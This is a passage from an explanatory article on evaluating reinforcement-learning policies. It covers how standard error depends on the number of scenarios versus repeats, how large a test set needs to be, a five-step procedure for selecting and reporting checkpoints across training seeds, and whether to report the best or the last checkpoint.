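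If each attempt either succeeds or fails, σ_b² and σ_w² add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall success rate. For a car with p = 0.60, the total is 0.24. Suppose each variance is half of that.

| Junctions (n) | Repeats of each (m) | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.110 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.036 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.015 |

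Trying 100 junctions once each gives a more accurate average than trying ten junctions 100 times each, and uses a tenth of the episodes. With 100 junctions, the standard error can't fall below 0.035, however many times each junction is repeated.

Repeated attempts at the same scenario are useful when new scenarios are scarce or hard to produce, or when engineers need to know how reliable the car is at one particular junction. They also help more with ranking checkpoints than with estimating a success rate. When two checkpoints face the same scenarios, much of the variation in difficulty cancels out in the comparison, so luck within each scenario, which repeats average out, matters more. Ten noisy attempts at each of 90 motions was therefore a reasonable way for Zhou and colleagues to choose among checkpoints, though more motions would have been better for the final test score.

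The size of the test set should depend on the difference the team needs to detect. Verma gives these 95% margins of error for a success rate near 50%:

| Questions | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 36 | ±16.3 points |
| 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |

Verma recommends 500 questions for choosing checkpoints and suggests this is enough to distinguish two that differ by five points, which is slightly optimistic because both scores contain error. If each checkpoint gets its own 500 questions, the margin of error for the difference is about ±6.2 points. Testing both on the same questions usually narrows it.

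### A procedure for choosing and reporting

The following procedure keeps the choice of a checkpoint separate from the measurement of its quality:

1. Write down the selection rule before training. It should say which checkpoints are candidates, which score decides and how the policy chooses its actions in tests. For example, the car's engineers could save a checkpoint every 100,000 steps and pick the one with the highest success rate on 1,000 validation junctions, taking the earlier one if there is a tie.
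2. Run every candidate on the same validation scenarios and apply the rule. If several scores are close, a second set of validation scenarios can decide between the leaders, provided the rule allows for it.
3. Run the chosen checkpoint and the final one once on untouched test scenarios. Keep the choice even if the final checkpoint turns out to score higher.
4. Repeat the whole procedure with several training seeds, choosing a checkpoint separately in each run.
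5. Report the test scores of both checkpoints for every seed, along with the number of candidates, scenarios and repeats.

The first step matters because a team that has seen the results can usually find a score that favours its preferred method. Verma compared four ways of stabilising training. COMBO had the best validation accuracy at step 40, while GSPO reached the highest training reward within 100 steps. In another of Verma's tests, a trained model beat the original by 16.7 points when it always chose its most likely next word, but lost by 23.6 points when it could reason at length first.

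Several seeds are necessary because one run can be unrepresentative. Smolyanskiy and Shock trained the same world model with the same seed and settings on two kinds of graphics card. The planner's average return peaked at 168.0 on one card and was still 157.6 over the last ten checkpoints. On the other, it peaked at 99.0 and fell to −31.9.

Detecting small differences between methods takes many runs. Verma measured a standard deviation of about five points across runs that differed only in their seed. With that much variation, detecting a five-point difference with 80% probability takes about 16 runs per method, and a two-point difference takes almost 100. A team that can do only three runs should show all three results and avoid claims about small differences.

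An invented report on the car shows how the results might look:

| Training seed | Step chosen | Validation success, chosen | Test success, chosen | Test success, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400,000 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 900,000 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 300,000 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Average | – | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

The validation scores are about five points too high on average. For the first two seeds, choosing a checkpoint made little difference. The third run deteriorated badly after an early peak, and its test score confirms that the early checkpoint was better. Reporting only the chosen checkpoints would have hidden the fact that one run in three failed late in training, while reporting only the final ones would have led readers to underestimate the car that the engineers could use.

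### Reporting the best checkpoint or the last

The main argument for reporting the best checkpoint is that a sensible team would use it. In the balance study, success swung widely between neighbouring checkpoints, so the quality of the last one depended largely on when training happened to stop. Training length can also distort comparisons between methods. In the ALFWorld experiments by Chen and colleagues, GiGPO, a rival to DARS, peaked at step 200 but trained until step 500. For the smaller model, it finished at 86.9%, compared with 96.9% for DARS. Part of that ten-point gap comes from GiGPO's decline after its peak, which early stopping could have avoided.

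If the training length was fixed in advance, reporting the last checkpoint prevents anyone from choosing one for its score. It also shows whether a method stays reliable without supervision, which matters when a team has no good validation set, for example because every trial on a real robot is slow and risky. Comparing best checkpoints tends to favour unstable methods and runs that save more often, since both get more chances at a high score. Choosing a checkpoint by validation and then testing it separately removes the inflated score, but a method that needs careful selection is still harder to use.

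*BiGym 2.0* reports the average score of the last five checkpoints, because choosing the best one would have meant using the evaluation episodes. Averaging reduces noise, but the result doesn't describe any single policy that someone could install on a robot. For most of the tasks, choosing the best checkpoint on a separate set of random seeds would have allowed a fair score, though it would have required more simulation. This wouldn't work for the dishwasher-closing task, which has only one starting state.

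The most important figure for a team choosing a policy to use is the test score of the checkpoint it selected on validation scenarios. Someone comparing training methods also needs the final checkpoint's test score, because a large gap between the two scores means the method works well only with careful checkpoint selection.
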